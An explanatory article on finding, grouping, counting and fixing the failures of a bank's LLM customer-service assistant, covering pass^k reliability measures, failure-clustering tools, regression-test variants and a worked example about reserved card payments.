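Failures belong in the same group if the same fix would probably solve them, even when their topics differ. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) gives an example from an AI agent that uses phone apps. When told to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers, the agent followed five and missed a sixth. When told to accept payment requests from roommates and coworkers on Venmo, it accepted two out of ten. In both cases it had read only the first page of results.

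Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 traces this way. They came from three models working with files, spreadsheets and databases, with 30 attempts per model at each of ten tasks. Roig started without fixed categories and found four recurring patterns. The last column of the table shows how each might appear at the bank.

| Pattern | Example from the study | Possible example at the bank |
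|---|---|---|
| Acting without checking | Guessing how a database is organised instead of inspecting it | Explaining a charge without looking it up |
| Replacing something missing with a plausible alternative | Using a similar item when the requested one doesn't exist | Explaining a different £30 payment |
| Being misled by irrelevant data | Drawing on a table that has nothing to do with the question | Quoting a business-account fee to a personal customer |
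| Breaking down on demanding tasks | Malformed tool calls and endless repetition | Repeating the same lookup until time runs out |

Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, did only slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter Granite 4 Small on some tasks. All three models date from 2025 and ran without extended reasoning, so newer ones may fail differently. The patterns are too broad to fix directly. The bank's developers can look for cases of "acting without checking", but they still need to know which lookup the assistant skipped and when.

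### Counting and ranking the groups

Once the bank has grouped the failures, it counts how often each group occurs. If staff find 48 failures about reserved sums in 30,000 replies sampled at random over a month, the bank estimates 160 such failures a day, with a 95% range of about 115 to 205. Complaints can't provide this figure because they are a targeted sample.

The bank then multiplies each count by a rough estimate of the harm.

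| Group | Failures a day | Estimated cost of each | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved sum described as a completed payment | 160 | £8 | £1,280 |
| Refund steps missing from an answer about a fee | 700 | £1 | £700 |
| Old interest rate quoted for a savings account | 30 | £20 | £600 |
| Unnecessary paragraph in a reply about opening hours | 900 | £0.05 | £45 |

The most common failure ranks last. Staff should still be able to move a group up the list when money is a poor measure of the harm. For example, if a few customers who use screen readers can never complete a dispute, the total cost may be small, but those customers have no service at all.

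### Automatic grouping with ProbeLLM and ProbeAgent

Reading every failure becomes impractical when there are thousands. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to group them automatically. An LLM compares each wrong answer with the correct one and describes the error. Software then turns the question and this description into a single embedding. Embedding the question alone would tend to group failures by topic, such as fuel payments, instead of by type of error.

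A clustering algorithm then groups failures where many embeddings lie close together and leaves isolated failures ungrouped. An LLM describes each cluster using a few typical failures and a few from its edge. Each edge failure is paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. At the bank, that question might be about a completed fuel payment. The correct answer would show that the assistant has trouble with reserved sums, not with petrol stations in general.

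A convincing explanation of a failure can still be wrong, so *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations on new tasks. Suppose an agent analyses a spreadsheet but stops without saving its report. The researchers' software might create a database task that also requires a saved file, then run the same agent on it. If the agent again stops without saving, the original explanation becomes more credible.

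They tested 22 agent configurations, each a model combined with the software that runs it, and collected 1,244 explained failures. From these, the system produced 536 descriptions of failure modes. It tried out 119 explanations on new tasks, with these results:

| Result on new tasks | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Error recurred in at least two-thirds of three or more tasks | 20 |
| Error recurred in a smaller share | 26 |
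| Error never recurred in three or more tasks | 48 |
| Fewer than three tasks tested | 25 |

About half of the explained errors with enough tests never recurred, so the bank shouldn't rewrite its prompt based on one well-explained trace. However, some of those errors may be intermittent. An agent that makes a mistake in one attempt out of ten has a 39% chance of avoiding it in nine attempts.

To check the descriptions, two people each judged 30 failures, each paired once with its assigned description and once with a similar one from another group. On average, they accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the alternatives. With only 30 failures, the true rejection rate could plausibly be between about 66% and 93%. An LLM judge agreed with 88.5% of the system's assignments for failures held back from the grouping, but this figure excludes failures that the system couldn't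 assign to any group.

Group size is harder to get right. When Huang and colleagues removed a rule that keeps groups compact, one group contained 650 of 961 failures. With the rule, the full collection of 1,244 failures split into 565 groups, an average of about two failures each. Groups this small are precise, but they make it hard to see which problem to fix first. The bank can use the software to form the initial groups and have staff merge those that need the same fix.

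### Telling chance from systematic failure

Because an LLM's replies vary, the developers replay a failed message ten times to find out whether the failure is systematic. If the assistant has a 2% chance of failing each time, the chance of two or more failures in ten replays is only about 1.6%. With a typical message about a reserved sum, the assistant would fail about eight of the ten replays.

Researchers summarise repeated attempts with pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced for customer-service agents. It is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works. A bank customer gets only one reply, so the bank needs pass^k.

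If c out of n attempts at a task succeeded, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If the assistant succeeds in eight of ten attempts, pass^3 is 56 ÷ 120, or 47%. Its pass@3 is 100%, because only two attempts failed, so any three must include a success.

The measure also shows whether failures are concentrated in certain tasks. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench when given one attempt, but only 25% when it had to succeed in all eight attempts. If it had a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded all eight times on only about 2% of them. GPT-4o must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and much weaker on others.

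According to *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), when repeated attempts share a hidden condition that affects success, pass^k is at least the average success rate raised to the power k. A large gap between the two is a reason to look for that condition. At the bank, it might be a type of account or a faulty server that handled all ten replays.

Newer models are far more reliable, but the gap between single-try and repeated accuracy hasn't disappeared. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across both repeated tries and variants. The researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four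 tries, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and these matter less for a text-only bank assistant.

Developers need repeated runs after a fix too. If n independent runs produce no failures, the earlier approximation of 3 ÷ n is too rough when n is small, so they use the exact limit:

Upper 95% limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

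After ten clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, or 52 of the 200 daily conversations about reserved sums. After 60 clean runs, it could still be as high as 5%, or ten conversations a day. The runs should also cover many different messages, because 60 clean replies to one message prove little about how the application will handle other customers' wording.

### Turning a failure into a regression test

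Developers run a regression test on every new version to check that an old failure hasn't returned. If the test contains only the original message, the assistant may pass because the developers wrote a fix for that exact wording.

Yuan and Qian create four kinds of variant from a failure. In one example, a program had to give an actor's full name, Michael Andrew Fox, but answered "Michael J. Fox". A positive variant asks for another person's full name. A negative variant asks for someone's professional name, where the full name would be wrong. A boundary variant keeps the original clues but asks for Fox's professional name. A stress variant adds articles about other people with similar names.

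The bank's developers can do the same with reserved sums:

| Variant | Situation | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | A hotel has reserved £200 as a deposit | Explain that the hotel hasn't taken the money |
| Negative | The customer doesn't recognise a pending £100 payment | Treat it as possible fraud and offer to block the card |
| Boundary | The petrol station has collected the full £100 for £40 of fuel | Explain how to dispute the payment |
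| Stress | An angry customer asks about three payments, one of them a reserved sum | Explain each payment correctly |

The developers write many examples of each kind and put half of them in a held-out set, which they don't look at while working on the fix. Yuan and Qian likewise don't use their final test questions to write prompts or create new examples. Their method raised the average score on eight benchmarks by 16.5 points over the original prompts.

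The tests need checking as well. In ProbeAgent, Huang and colleagues first checked whether a known correct solution passed each test and whether doing nothing failed it. These checks rejected 349 of 1,451 attempts to build a test, and a separate AI reviewer rejected another 638. The most common fault, found in 565 attempts, was a shortcut that made it possible to pass without doing the intended work. The bank's test would have this fault if it only checked that the reply didn't contain the word "dispute", because an assistant that refused to answer would pass.

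Rules can't check some items in the table, such as whether an explanation is clear. For failures that need an LLM judge, Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples per failure mode.

### When a fix harms other cases

Adding a few sentences to a prompt to fix one failure can affect unrelated replies. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* tested this with two small models and 30 cases for each type of task. Adding generic rules to the prompt raised Qwen 2.5's successes from 4 to 22 on data extraction but cut them from 26 to 9 on answering questions with citations.

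With Llama 3, those rules slightly improved the cited answers, from 19 to 22, so developers can't assume that a prompt change will have the same effect after they switch models. The study ran each case only once, so a difference as small as 19 to 22 may be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain a fall from 26 to 9. Larger models may be less sensitive to such additions.

Retraining a model on its failures carries a similar risk. In *Pioneer Agent*, Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) simulated logs from small deployed models and found that simple retraining lowered performance by up to 43 points. Their system trains on corrected failures, similar-looking cases that need a different answer, and examples from the earlier training data. It accepts a new model only if it passes a set of past failures and gets no more than two previously correct examples wrong. Performance improved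 or stayed the same in all seven scenarios, though the researchers designed both the system and the benchmark.

The bank applies the same two conditions to prompt changes, using its 500 saved messages as the second set. Comparing averages could hide the damage, because ten messages that improve would cancel out ten that get worse. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) instead runs each task several times and counts it as solved only if every run succeeds. It then uses McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks whose status changed. If the change made no real difference, about as many tasks should improve as get worse.

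### From complaint to verified fix

Suppose a customer complains that the assistant told him to dispute a £100 fuel payment, but a member of staff then told him there was nothing to dispute. The trace shows that the assistant called the right tool, which returned the amount with the code "AUTH", meaning the petrol station had only reserved the money.

Developers search the logs for other conversations where the customer asked about a payment with this code, and find about 200 a day. Staff read a random sample of 100 and mark 80 as failures. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 72% to 88%, or about 144 to 176 failures a day, which is narrower than the estimate from the nightly samples.

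The developers next replay the customer's message ten times, and the assistant's reply is wrong eight times. They replace "AUTH" with "reserved, not yet collected" in the tool's result and replay the message ten more times. All ten replies are correct. The assistant had probably misread "AUTH", although ten correct replies can't rule out a remaining problem.

Before changing the tool, which another team maintains, they try the quicker fix of adding "Never advise a customer to dispute a pending payment" to the system prompt. The fuel and hotel messages now pass, but the negative variants fail. When a customer doesn't recognise a pending payment, the assistant tells them to wait until it clears, which could give a thief several more days with the card.

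The new instruction also makes some other responses worse. The developers run each of the 500 saved messages five times under the old and new prompts. Ten messages that passed all five runs under the old prompt now fail at least once, and two that failed at least once now pass all five. If improvements and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Several of the ten are about ordinary disputes, and the assistant is now reluctant to explain the process for them. The developers remove the instruction.

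The other team then changes the tool to return the plain description instead of the code. The developers test the new version on 60 held-out examples, 15 of each variant, and all 60 pass. That limits the failure rate for the whole mixture to about 5%, but 15 passes on a single variant are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 18%. Because a mistake about fraud would do the most harm, they write 45 more examples of the negative variant, and those also pass. Of the 500 saved messages, four become reliable and three stop being reliable, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff still read the replies to those three and find no connection with the change.

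The bank releases the new version to 5% of customers, who together have about ten conversations a day about reserved sums. After six days, staff have read all 60 conversations and found one failure. The failure rate is 1.7%, with an upper limit of about 9%, compared with 80% before. Across all customers, that would mean about three failures a day, and probably no more than 18.

The bank extends the release to everyone, adds the held-out examples to its regression tests and keeps running the log search every night. Developers can now see those examples, so the next fix will need new held-out examples. The one remaining failure involved a hotel abroad, where the reserved sum had changed with the exchange rate. Staff record it and search the logs for similar cases.
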